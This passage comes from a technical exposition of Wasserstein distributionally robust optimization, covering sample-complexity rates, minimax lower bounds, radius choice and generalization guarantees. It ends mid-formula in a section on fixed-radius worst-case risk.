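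The bound therefore holds for every sample. If the data are bounded, the distance also varies little from one sample to the next. Replacing one example changes only $1/n$ of the mass of $P_n$, so standard concentration inequalities limit the typical variation of the distance to order $n^{-1/2}$, which is much less than $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is large.

### Whether another estimator does better

The covering argument applies only to distributions on $n$ points, so it does not cover estimators that fit a smooth density to the data. An estimator that always guesses the uniform distribution has zero error when $P$ is uniform, so a lower bound for all estimators has to consider many possible distributions at once.

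Suppose a distribution on the unit cube puts mass $1/n$ in each of $n$ equal cells with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$. For each cell, a coin flip decides whether the mass sits at the cell's centre or at one of its corners. The statistician knows everything about the distribution except the results of the coin flips, and sees $n$ examples.

About 37 percent of the cells will contain no example, since the chance that all $n$ examples miss a given cell is $(1-1/n)^n$. The sample gives no information about the coin flips for those cells. Let $f$ be the function that equals the distance to the nearest wall inside one empty cell and zero outside it. The average of $f$ under $P$ is half a side length times $1/n$ if the cell's mass is at the centre, and zero otherwise. The estimate gives a single value for this average, so its error, averaged over the two possibilities, is at least a quarter of a side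 length times $1/n$.

The functions for different cells can be added together with either sign, and the sum still has a Lipschitz constant of 1. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, the errors in the empty cells therefore add up, and the expected distance between the estimate and $P$, averaged over the coin flips, is at least about

$$0.37\times\tfrac14\times n^{-1/d}\ \approx\ 0.09\,n^{-1/d}.$$

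If the average error over all outcomes of the coin flips is this large, at least one outcome gives an error this large. So no estimator can guarantee a better rate than $n^{-1/d}$ for all distributions on the cube, and in three or more dimensions the empirical distribution achieves this rate.

*Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) studies estimation when an adversary can inspect the sample and replace up to a given fraction of the examples. The estimator discards that fraction and uses the empirical distribution of the rest. It keeps the subset that is furthest, in Wasserstein distance of order 1, from the full corrupted sample, because removing influential outliers shifts the distribution the most.

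They prove that this is minimax optimal over distributions with bounded covariance. The proof requires the corrupt examples to be either far from the clean data or locally indistinguishable from it. The estimator still converges slowly in high dimensions, because it is supported on at most $n$ points and the covering bound therefore applies to it. Minimax optimality means that no other procedure has a better worst-case rate over this broad family.

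### What smoothness and a known shape can add

The distributions in the coin-flip argument are extremely jagged, and ruling them out makes the problem easier. Suppose that $P$ has a density with $m$ bounded derivatives. Within a cell with sides of length $h$, a hidden bump can then raise or lower the density by only about $h^m$. The sample fails to reveal bumps of this size as long as they are smaller than the random variation in the number of examples per cell, which is about $(nh^d)^{-1/2}$ in relative terms. The largest cells for which this holds have sides of length $h=n^{-1/(d+2m)}$. Overlooking these bumps puts a share of about $h^m$ of the mass in the wrong place, at a distance of about $h$, so the error is at least of order

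$$h^{1+m}=n^{-(1+m)/(d+2m)}.$$

Suitable density estimators achieve this rate in three or more dimensions. For $d=10$, it improves on $n^{-1/10}$ as follows.

| Bounded derivatives | Exponent of $n$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 1,024 times as much |
| 1 | −0.17 | 64 times |
| 2 | −0.21 | 25 times |
| 10 | −0.37 | 6.6 times |

A smooth source does not improve the empirical distribution's rate of convergence, since the covering argument used the uniform distribution, which is as smooth as a distribution on the cube can be. Centring the ambiguity set on a smooth density estimate would allow a smaller radius, but the dual formula would then contain an integral over the estimated density instead of an average over $n$ examples.

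A stronger assumption about the shape of $P$ removes the dimension from the exponent. Kuhn and colleagues discuss distributions such as the normal, for which the only unknowns are the mean and the covariance matrix, or 65 numbers in ten dimensions. The distance between the fitted and the true distribution then shrinks at the parametric rate of $n^{-1/2}$. If the true distribution is not of the assumed kind, part of the error remains however large the sample is.

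### Data near a low-dimensional set

The exponent also improves if the data fill only a small part of the space. In the extreme case, $P$ puts half its mass on each of two points. The sample can then differ from $P$ only in the share of examples at each point. That share is typically off by an amount proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance shrinks at that rate in any dimension.

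More generally, suppose that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ inside a space of dimension $d$. For example, a photograph of an object may have thousands of pixels, but if only the light and the angle change, a handful of numbers determine the image. Cutting the space into cubes with sides of length $2^{-j}$ gives $2^{dj}$ cubes, but the surface passes through only about $2^{kj}$ of them. The others contain no data, so they contribute no counting error. Replacing $d$ by $k$ in the sum over scales therefore gives a rate of $n^{-1/k}$ if $k$ is at least 3.

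Weed and Bach (2019) made this precise with a definition of dimension that counts how many small balls it takes to cover most of the mass. Their analysis also covers data that form a thin layer around a low-dimensional surface instead of lying exactly on it. Cubes larger than the layer's thickness are too coarse to resolve the extra dimensions, so the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$ until it is about as small as the thickness, and then shrinks at the slower rate for $d$ dimensions. For realistic sample sizes, the faster rate may be the only one that matters.

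The gain is automatic because the empirical distribution does not depend on $k$. Setting a radius in advance, however, requires knowing $k$ or an upper bound on it. Otherwise, a radius based on the number of recorded variables will be far too large.

### Orders above 1, and the distance versus its power

These rates appear in different forms in the literature. Fournier and Guillin bound the average transport cost, which for orders $p \geq 1$ is the Wasserstein distance raised to the power $p$. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates their theorem with the power written out. Taking the $p$-th root of this bound gives the rate for the distance itself.

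| Order and dimension | Distance to the power $p$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ below $d/2$ | $n^{-p/d}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ |
| $p$ above $d/2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/(2p)}$ |
| Example: $p=2$, $d=10$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ |

In the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the radius of a ball of order $p$ shrinks like $n^{-p/d}$, which is the rate for the $p$-th power of the distance rather than the distance itself. The two rates are the same at order 1. At order 2 in ten dimensions, the tutorial's radius would shrink like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it would take 32 times as much data.

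The covering bound rules this out. For the uniform distribution on the cube, the distance of order 1 is at least a constant times $n^{-1/10}$ for every sample, and the distance of order 2 is at least as large. A ball whose radius shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$ would therefore exclude the true distribution once $n$ is large enough. The correct exponent for the radius is $1/d$, here $1/10$, so halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, as at order 1.

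Wasserstein distances of high order can also converge slowly for a separate reason, which applies even in one dimension. Suppose the population consists of two groups with a gap between them, and the sample has slightly too many examples from one group. The excess fraction, typically of order $n^{-1/2}$, has to be moved across the gap. At order 2, the average squared distance moved is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the Wasserstein distance is of order $n^{-1/4}$, even if the density within each group is smooth.

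At order infinity, only the longest move counts, so the distance is at least the width of the gap unless the sample contains exactly the right proportion of each group. More data does not remove this lower bound, so for such a population, a ball of order infinity cannot shrink as the sample grows and still contain $P$ with high probability. Adversarial training, which uses this ball, may still be useful for other reasons.

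### From containing the true distribution to bounding the risk

The slow rate enters worst-case training through a guarantee by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, which uses the Wasserstein distance of order 1 and has a short proof.

It starts from the assumption that $P$ has light tails, which means that the expectation of $\exp(\|z\|^a)$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded data always satisfy this. Fournier and Guillin's results then limit the probability of an unusually distant sample. In three or more dimensions, for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1,

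$$\Pr\{W_1(P_n,P)\ge\varepsilon\}\ \le\ c_1\exp(-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{d}),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how light the tails are. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius

$$\varepsilon_n(\delta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d},$$

provided that $n$ is large enough for this to be at most 1. A ball of this radius around the sample contains $P$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

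Whenever the ball contains $P$, the risk of a model under $P$ is one of the risks over which the adversary maximizes. The worst-case risk is then at least as high as the true risk:

$$R(P,\theta)\ \le\ \sup_{Q\,:\,W_1(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon_n(\delta)}R(Q,\theta).$$

This holds for all models at the same time, including the one that worst-case training selects using the data, because whether the ball contains $P$ does not depend on the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the minimized worst-case risk is therefore an upper bound on the selected model's true risk. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this bound a certificate.

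The radius needed for this guarantee does not depend on how rich the class of models is, and would stay the same even if the class contained every possible loss function. Bounds for ordinary training normally get worse as the class gets richer, because a richer class leaves more room for the optimizer's curse. The guarantee avoids this because containing $P$ within a small Wasserstein ball already controls the average of every function with a bounded slope.

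A higher confidence level requires only a slightly larger radius. In ten dimensions, reducing the failure probability $\delta$ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent increases the radius by at most 9 percent, because the radius depends on $\delta$ only through the tenth root of a logarithm.

The bound can also cover a later change in the population. If the new population lies within distance $\rho$ of $P$ and the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n(\delta)$ contains $P$, then the ball with the same center and radius $\varepsilon_n(\delta)+\rho$ contains the new population, by the triangle inequality.

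Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that the certificate converges to the lowest achievable risk as $n$ grows, if the loss does not jump upwards and grows at most in proportion to the distance from the origin. This result requires the failure probabilities $\delta$ to have a finite sum over all $n$. They suggest, for example, $\delta=\exp(-\sqrt n)$, which gives a radius of order $n^{-1/(2d)}$, so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about a million times as much data. Choosing $\delta=1/n^2$ also satisfies the condition and gives a radius within a logarithmic factor of $n^{-1/d}$. Convergence in the limit is therefore little guide to the bound at any realistic sample size.

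### Why the ball does not have to contain the true distribution

A simple example shows how loose the certificate can be. Suppose the data are uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube and a model's loss is $|z_1-\tfrac12|$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate. The true risk is 0.25, and the average loss on a sample of a million examples estimates it with a standard error of only 0.00014.

By the covering bound, a ball around this sample must have a radius of at least 0.21 to contain $P$. The adversary can raise the loss by one unit per unit of distance by pushing the first coordinate towards the nearer side of the cube. The worst-case risk is therefore at least 0.46, nearly twice the true risk.

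Kuhn and colleagues generalize this calculation. At order 1, with no limits on where the data may lie, the worst-case risk for any loss that is convex in the data equals the average loss on the sample plus $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant $L$. For non-convex losses, the worst-case risk is at most this sum. If the radius $\varepsilon$ has to be of order $n^{-1/d}$, the certificate for a convex loss exceeds the average loss by a margin of the same order.

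Now let the radius be 0.001. The ball then never contains $P$, whatever the sample, so the first step of the proof always fails. But the worst-case risk is the sample's average loss plus 0.001, which falls below the true risk only if that average is too low by more than 0.001, or about seven standard errors. For this model, the bound therefore still holds with very high probability.

The other nine coordinates do not affect the loss, so most of the 0.21 distance between the sample and $P$ comes from differences that do not change the loss.

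Kuhn and colleagues also note that, in general, the guarantee does not require the ball to contain $P$ with high probability, although that is sufficient. The smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain $P$, and they mention conditions under which a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ is enough. In the example above, that would be about 0.0015, up to a constant. The calculation for one fixed model does not prove that such a small radius is enough for a model chosen using the data, because the optimizer's curse then applies and the bound has to hold for many models at once.

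Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula for the radius in practice. Besides the possibility that the bound holds when $P$ lies outside the ball, they give two other reasons. The constants from Fournier and Guillin's proof are so conservative that the ball fails to contain $P$ much less often than the chosen $\delta$ allows. The formula also gives the same radius for every sample of a given size, although the sample contains information about how large the radius needs to be.

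They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate radius on held-out examples, or by the bootstrap, which repeats the training on random resamples of the data. These radii are usually much smaller than $\varepsilon_n(\delta)$, so the proof above does not cover them. A guarantee for such a radius needs an argument that does not rely on the ball containing $P$.

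## Bounding ordinary risk with a much smaller radius

To bound the ordinary risk of a trained model, we only need the worst-case risk around the sample to exceed the risk under $P$ for the models that training might select. For model classes of moderate size, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is often enough.

### The penalty only has to exceed the sampling error

At order 1, the worst-case risk of a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most its average loss on the sample plus $\varepsilon L$, and the two are equal for convex losses on an unbounded data space. Gao gives a condition for equality that some non-convex losses also satisfy. On an unbounded space, the loss must keep rising at a rate that approaches $L$ arbitrarily far out, which excludes losses that level off.

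When the two are equal, worst-case training is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of $\varepsilon L$. The worst-case risk is then an upper bound on the true risk whenever

$$R(P,\theta)-R(P_n,\theta)\ \le\ \varepsilon L.$$

The left-hand side is the sampling error of an average. If the loss has standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and falls short of the true risk by more than 1.645 standard errors in about 5 percent of samples. For one model fixed in advance, the bound therefore holds with about 95 percent probability if

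$$\varepsilon = 1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{L}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $\sigma=L=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this radius is 0.016. A ball that contains the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional unit cube needs a radius of at least 0.17 by the simple covering argument, and at least 0.33 by the sharper one. On that cube, a loss with $L=1$ has a standard deviation of at most $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, so the radius of 0.016 can be reduced further, to 0.005, for any single model of this kind.

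Only the ratio $\sigma/L$ matters here. If $P$ has very heavy tails, the loss can have a huge standard deviation although its slope is never above 1, and the penalty is then too small. Gao rules this out by assuming that for some constant $\tau$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$W_1(Q,P)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds for some $\tau$ exactly when $\exp(a\|z\|^2)$ has a finite expectation for some $a>0$, so the tails must be about as light as those of a normal distribution. Bounded data always qualify.

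A rough argument shows how this condition controls the sampling error. Suppose the average loss on the sample is too low by an amount $e$. The sample then looks as if it came from another distribution $Q$, under which the risk is lower by $e$. Such a $Q$ must be at least $e/L$ away from $P$ in Wasserstein distance, so its divergence from $P$ is at least $e^2/(\tau L^2)$. The probability that $n$ draws from $P$ look like draws from $Q$ falls roughly like $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P))$. Setting this equal to $e^{-t}$ and solving for $e$ gives the bound that Gao uses, which holds with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$:

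$$R(P,\theta)\ \le\ R(P_n,\theta)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}.$$

The error bound and the penalty are now both proportional to $L$, so one radius works for flat and steep losses alike.

A loss that fails the condition for equality may still allow a radius of this order. Gao's example is a shop that predicts demand from product features. Each unsold unit costs $h$ and each unit of unmet demand costs $b$. The adversary cannot always raise the cost by the full $\varepsilon L$, but Gao shows that the adversary can always raise it by at least a fraction $\min(h,b)/\max(h,b)$ of that amount. If unmet demand costs four times as much as unsold stock, a radius four times as large makes up for the shortfall, and halving the radius still takes about four times as much data.

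### Linear models

Some of the earliest results with this smaller radius concern linear models, where the loss depends on the inputs only through a weighted sum $\theta\cdot x$. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is proportional to the norm of the coefficient vector $\theta$, so worst-case training at order 1 adds a penalty on that norm.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) used this equivalence for linear regression and classification, and for kernel methods, which are linear in transformed inputs. According to Gao, their radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, and their guarantee holds for every sample size and for all the models at once. It requires light tails, and the bound grows linearly with $d$. Le and Malick point out that the guarantee also assumes the coefficient vectors stay a minimum distance from zero.

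This assumption lets the penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ cover a leftover error. A bound that covers many models at once usually contains a small error term $e_n$, often of order $1/n$, that is the same for all of them. The penalty goes to zero as the coefficients do, so near zero it cannot cover $e_n$. But if every coefficient vector has length at least $c$, then $e_n\le (e_n/c)\|\theta\|$, and increasing the radius by $e_n/c$ is enough. Gao uses this step to obtain a bound of the same form as the earlier one.

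There is also a geometric reason why linear models need only a small ball. The risk of a linear model with coefficient vector $\theta$ of length 1 depends only on the distribution of $\theta\cdot x$. This distribution is one-dimensional, so its empirical version from $n$ examples is typically within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the true one. By moving the examples along $\theta$, the adversary can give $\theta\cdot x$ its true distribution while shifting the sample by only that distance. For each direction, a small ball therefore contains some distribution that agrees with $P$ in that direction. No single distribution in the ball agrees with $P$ in every direction unless the ball contains $P$, but bounding the risk of one linear model does not require one. A guarantee for all directions at once needs a somewhat larger radius, which grows with the number of coefficients.

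This argument compares whole distributions of $\theta\cdot x$, so it can also cover criteria other than the expected loss. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) studies such criteria for linear decision rules, including conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fixed share of outcomes, which investors use to compare portfolios. The paper's bounds hold for finite samples and avoid the curse of dimensionality for Wasserstein balls of any order. They don't cover neural networks trained on the raw inputs, because the decision rules must be linear.

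### A ball that contains one suitable distribution

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy took a different approach, which concerns the best model rather than the risk. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) explains it in detail. Let $\theta^*$ be the model with the lowest risk under $P$. The ball must contain at least one distribution under which $\theta^*$ is also the best model, but it need not contain $P$.

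For a smooth loss that is convex in the parameters, $\theta^*$ is the best model under $Q$ when the gradient of the loss averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^*;z)]=0.$$

This is one equation for each parameter. For $Q$ to be close to $P$ in Wasserstein distance, the two must give nearly the same average for every function of bounded slope.

Estimating a mean shows how much smaller the ball can be. With the squared loss $\|z-\theta\|^2$, the best $\theta$ under any distribution is its mean, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with the same mean as $P$. Shifting every example by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean produces such a distribution with the least average movement. For uniform data on the ten-dimensional unit cube and $n=10{,}000$, this difference is shorter than 0.012 in about 95 percent of samples. A radius of 0.012 is then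 enough if the adversary may move points slightly outside the cube, whereas a ball that contains $P$ needs a radius of at least 0.33.

In general, the distance from the sample to the nearest suitable distribution is called the Wasserstein profile function. (Some versions, including the tutorial's, use the squared distance.) Blanchet and colleagues show that at order 2, $n$ times the squared distance converges to a limiting distribution. If $\eta$ is the 95 percent quantile of that limit, the radius is $\sqrt{\eta/n}$. Unlike the coverage formula, this gives a usable number, because one can estimate $\eta$ from the data by training an ordinary model, computing the covariance of the loss gradients across the examples, and simulating normal vectors with that covariance.

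The resulting guarantee is about the parameters. The set of models that are optimal under some distribution in the ball contains $\theta^*$ with a probability that approaches 95 percent as $n$ grows while $d$ stays fixed. Gao objects that robust methods are often most attractive when the sample is small compared with the dimension, where the limit theorem gives no bound on the error.

Blanchet and colleagues do describe one high-dimensional case, linear regression with many more inputs than examples. If the distance between two input vectors is their largest difference in any coordinate, and labels cannot change, worst-case training is the same as the square-root lasso, a standard method that sets many coefficients to zero. The profile method then gives a radius that grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. Going from 10 inputs to 10,000 increases the radius by only about 63 percent at the 95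 percent level. Statisticians had independently derived the same penalty for the square-root lasso.

The tutorial also describes how the radius affects the trained model when $d$ is fixed and the loss is smooth. With a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, worst-case training shifts the parameters towards models whose loss is less sensitive to changes in the data, by an amount of the same order as the random error of ordinary training. If the radius shrinks faster, this shift becomes negligible. If it shrinks more slowly, the error in the trained parameters is generally of the same order as the radius. Using the coverage radius therefore loosens the certificate and also makes the parameters converge more slowly, so that halving their error takes about $2^d$ times as much data.

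### How the size of the class enters

Gao's main results cover general losses at finite sample sizes. The inequality with $\tau$ applies to one model, but training compares many. If there are $M$ models and the bound fails for each with probability at most $e^{-t}$, the probability that it fails for at least one is at most $Me^{-t}$. Replacing $t$ with $t+\log M$ restores the original confidence level.

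A class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many models. Gao covers the parameter space with a grid so fine that every model is within $1/n$ of a grid point, and then applies the bound to the grid. The difference between a model and its nearest grid point adds a leftover error of order $1/n$, provided that the loss does not change too quickly with the parameters. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most the number of parameters times $\log(1+2Bn)$, where $B$ is the diameter of the parameter space. The radius becomes

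$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\big(t+\text{number of parameters}\times\log(1+2Bn)\big)}{n}}.$$

The following table gives the values of this formula for standard normal data, for which $\tau=2$ in every dimension, with $B=1$ and a confidence level of about 95 percent. The last row uses the covering argument, adapted to the normal distribution in ten dimensions.

| What the radius has to cover | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
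|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| A million models | 0.058 | 0.0058 |
| A class with 10 parameters | 0.14 | 0.017 |
| A class with 1,000 parameters | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| The true distribution, $d=10$ | at least 0.83 | at least 0.52 |

With a hundred times as much data, the radius for each class shrinks by a factor of at least eight, while the lower bound in the last row falls by less than half. But with 1,000 parameters and only 10,000 examples, the formula gives a radius larger than that lower bound. For a neural network with more parameters than examples, counting parameters gives no useful radius.

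In the extreme case, where the class includes every loss with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the same requirement forces the ball to contain $P$. If the worst-case risk bounds the true risk for all these losses, then none of them has an average under $P$ that exceeds its sample average by more than $\varepsilon$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, the distance from the sample to $P$ is then at most $\varepsilon$, the radius of the ball. The slow rate is therefore unavoidable for this class, and a smaller radius is possible only because the models in use are a small part of it. Le and Malick say it is unclear whether a dimension-free guarantee is possible for nonparametric losses, which have no fixed number of parameters.

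Counting parameters can overstate how rich a class of models is, so Gao also derives bounds from how well the class can fit random noise, comparing only models whose losses vary by a similar amount. For linear predictions whose coefficient vector has bounded length, this gives a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ that does not depend explicitly on $d$ or the number of parameters.

The dimension can still affect this radius through the constant, which is at least proportional to the square root of the average squared length of the input vector. If there are $d$ inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that average is $d$, and the radius is at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The radius is free of $d$ only if the typical length of the input vector stays bounded as $d$ grows. In Gao's example of a two-layer neural network, trained at order 2 with restrictions on the weights, the radius grows like the square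 root of the number of hidden units. These results therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality in the exponent of $n$, but not necessarily in the constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the radius takes four times as much data in any dimension.

### Bounds without a leftover error

In Gao's bounds, the true risk is at most the worst-case risk plus an error term of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This error term is usually small, but because of it, the training objective alone is not quite an upper bound. In 2023, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick removed this error term for distances of order 2 in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*.

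Their proof uses the dual formula, which at order 2 minimizes $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ plus an average over the examples, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. Suppose that this average differs from its expectation under $P$ by at most $s$, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, and that the minimizing $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda_0$. For any $\lambda\ge\lambda_0$, the error $s$ is at most $\lambda s/\lambda_0$, so it can be treated as a reduction of $\varepsilon^2$ by $s/\lambda_0$. The worst-case risk around the sample with squared radius $\varepsilon^2$ is then at least the worst-case risk around $P$ with squared radius $\varepsilon^2-s/\lambda_0$. If this smaller squared radius is not negative, the ball around $P$ contains $P$, so the true risk is at most the worst-case risk around the sample, with no added error term.

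The required radius depends on the dual multiplier, which is the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the budget $\varepsilon^2$. Let $G$ be the root mean square of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. At a small radius, the adversary can raise the risk by about $\varepsilon G$, so the multiplier is about $G/(2\varepsilon)$. The budget then falls by about $2\varepsilon s/G$, which is less than $\varepsilon^2$ once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2s/G$. The required radius is therefore of order $n^{-1/2}$, but only if $G$ is not close to zero.

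Azizian and colleagues therefore assume that $G$ has a positive lower bound across all models. They also assume that the data lie in a bounded convex set and that the losses are smooth. These conditions cover, for example, logistic regression with coefficients bounded away from zero, and many neural networks with smooth activation functions. They exclude networks with the common ReLU activation because it has a kink at zero.

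A one-dimensional example shows why the condition on the gradient is needed. Half of the population is at 0 and the other half is at 3. The loss is 0 up to the point 1, rises linearly to 1 at the point 2, and stays at 1 after that, so the risk is one half. With 10,000 examples, the share of the sample at 3 falls short of one half by at least 0.0082 about 5 percent of the time. To make up for a shortfall of 0.0082, the adversary has to move 0.82 percent of the mass from 0 to 2.

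At order 1 this requires an average distance of 0.0082 × 2, so a radius of 0.016 is enough. At order 2 the average squared distance is 0.0082 × 4, or 0.033, so the radius has to be √0.033, or about 0.18. The order-2 radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, even though the data are one-dimensional. The gradient is zero wherever there are data, so the assumption by Azizian and colleagues excludes this case. Gao's results for order 2 exclude it too, because they assume the inequality with $\tau$ for the order-2 distance, which a population made up of separated groups never satisfies.

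Le and Malick's theorem does cover examples like this one. It allows any continuous loss, including those of ReLU networks, and any continuous transport cost, including costs for changing categorical variables such as a person's occupation. It requires that the data lie in a bounded set, that the model class is not too rich, and that no model's loss is already at its maximum across the whole population.

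Their radius limits the average transport cost itself, so comparing it with other results requires care. If the cost is the distance, a limit of order $n^{-1/2}$ is an ordinary radius in the 1-Wasserstein distance. If the cost is the squared distance, the same limit corresponds to a 2-Wasserstein distance of order $n^{-1/4}$. Halving that distance takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in the theorem by Azizian and colleagues. Neither exponent depends on $d$, and the example with two groups suggests that the slower rate comes from dropping the condition on the gradient.

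The constants in the general theorem are also very large. Le and Malick's limit on the transport cost is $\alpha/\sqrt n$, where $\alpha$ grows with the richness of the class and as the smallest possible dual multiplier falls. For linear regression with squared distances, they prove that this multiplier is at least ½ if the class includes the model with all coefficients at zero. With a value of ½, $\alpha$ is at least 384. For 10,000 examples, the limit on the average squared distance is then at least 3.84, which corresponds to a radius of nearly 2. If the data lie in a ball of diameter 2, the adversary could move almost any example almost anywhere in the ball. Le and Malick list the constants as a limitation and suggest using the structure of particular models to improve them. For now, I would take the theorem as evidence about the exponent and choose the radius some other way.

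### Protection against a real shift

The main objection to these results is that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ gives little protection against a change in the population. Consider again the commuter who recorded rain on 10 percent of days. Write 0 for a dry day and 1 for a rainy one. Her drive takes 30 minutes, plus 40 if it rains. With 100 recorded days, the formula for a single model gives a radius of about 0.05. The adversary can raise the share of rainy days to 15 percent, so the worst-case average drive is 36 minutes. The train takes 40, so she drives. A change to 30 percent rain is a shift of 0.2, four times the radius. With 10,000 recorded days, the radius would be 0.005, and the method would be almost the same as ordinary training.

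At this radius, worst-case training is best understood as regularization, meaning the addition of a penalty that favours simpler or less sensitive models. It does not improve the rate of convergence. Gao shows that the robust model's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, and ordinary training achieves the same order under standard conditions.

One reply is that a regularizer is the right tool if the population will not change. The only problem then is the optimizer's curse, which weakens as the sample grows, so the correction should weaken too. Unlike the average training loss, the objective also gives an upper bound on the trained model's risk. The robust estimates can also be more stable. Blanchet and colleagues compare least squares with its robust version on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 examples and two inputs. When the correlation between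 the inputs is 0.95 or −0.95, the robust coefficients vary much less across datasets, although they are biased towards zero.

A better reply, I think, is that the radius does not have to shrink. The theorem by Azizian and colleagues also covers a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. With high probability, the worst-case risk around the sample is at least the risk under every distribution $Q$ for which

$$W_2(P,Q)\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_n)},$$

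where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If $\varepsilon_n$ were 0.02, for example, a radius of 0.5 would cover every shift of up to 0.49. The coverage argument would instead add the shift to the distance between the sample and $P$. For uniform data on the ten-dimensional cube and 10,000 examples, its radius would have to be at least 0.82. Under the smaller radius, the allowance for sampling error is 0.01 instead of 0.33. Le and Malick's proof gives a similar guarantee for general transport costs, with a budget that is smaller by $\alpha/\sqrt n$.

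Both theorems stop being useful if the radius is too large. At what both papers call the critical radius, the adversary can move the whole population to points where some model in the class has its highest loss. Beyond that radius, the model's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss, whatever the data. The theorem by Azizian and colleagues holds for radii up to roughly half the critical one.

At a fixed radius, the certificate also stays above the ordinary risk however much data there is. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, it can overstate the model's risk by about $\varepsilon L$ if the population does not change. The certificate does not overstate the worst-case risk in the same way. Azizian and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk around the sample is at most the worst-case risk around $P$ at a slightly larger radius, $\sqrt{\varepsilon(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_n)}$, and that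 the difference between the two radii shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

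## Worst-case risk at a fixed radius: one model, then a class of models

When the radius is fixed to cover a real shift, we want to estimate the worst-case risk around the true distribution $P$, and we use the data only to approximate $P$, the centre of the ball. We write $R_\varepsilon(Q,\theta)$ for the worst-case risk of model $\theta$ over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $Q$. The error to control is the difference between $R_\varepsilon(P_n,\theta)$, which we can compute, and $R_\varepsilon(P,\theta)$.

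### One model

If it rains on a share $q$ of days and the climate may shift that share by up to 0.2, the commuter's worst-case average drive takes $30+40(q+0.2)$ minutes. The shift adds a known eight minutes, so the only error comes from estimating $q$. With rain on 10 percent of 100 recorded days, the estimate of $q$ has a standard error of 0.03, or 1.2 minutes of driving. This error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with the number of days $n$, and no procedure can improve on that rate in general, because an unknown share can't be estimated any faster from independent draws.

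A general bound based on the Wasserstein distance overstates how hard this is. At order 1, moving the centre of the ball from $P_n$ to $P$ changes the worst-case risk by at most $L\cdot W_1(P_n,P)$, which shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. For uniform data on the ten-dimensional unit cube, this bound is still at least $0.21L$ with a million examples.

The dual formula gives a much better bound. For a price $\lambda$, define the penalized loss

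$$\ell_\lambda(\theta;z)=\sup_{z'}\big[\ell(\theta;z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^p\big].$$

The worst-case risk around any centre is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ plus the average penalized loss under that centre. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the same for the sample and the population. Two minima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the functions being minimized, so

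$$|R_\varepsilon(P_n,\theta)-R_\varepsilon(P,\theta)|\ \le\ \sup_{\lambda}\ \big|\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell_\lambda]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda]\big|.$$

The right-hand side involves one average for each value of a single number, whereas the Wasserstein distance involves an average for every function of bounded slope. The penalized loss may be hard to compute in high dimensions, but it is a fixed function of $z$, so its average over $n$ examples behaves like any other average.

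Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $M$, that it has Lipschitz constant $L$, and that no two data points can be further apart than $\Delta$. At order 1, no price above $L$ is ever needed, since at $\lambda=L$ the adversary already gains nothing by moving. Place $n$ evenly spaced prices between 0 and $L$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, controls the average at each of them, and a price between two grid points changes the penalized loss very little. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

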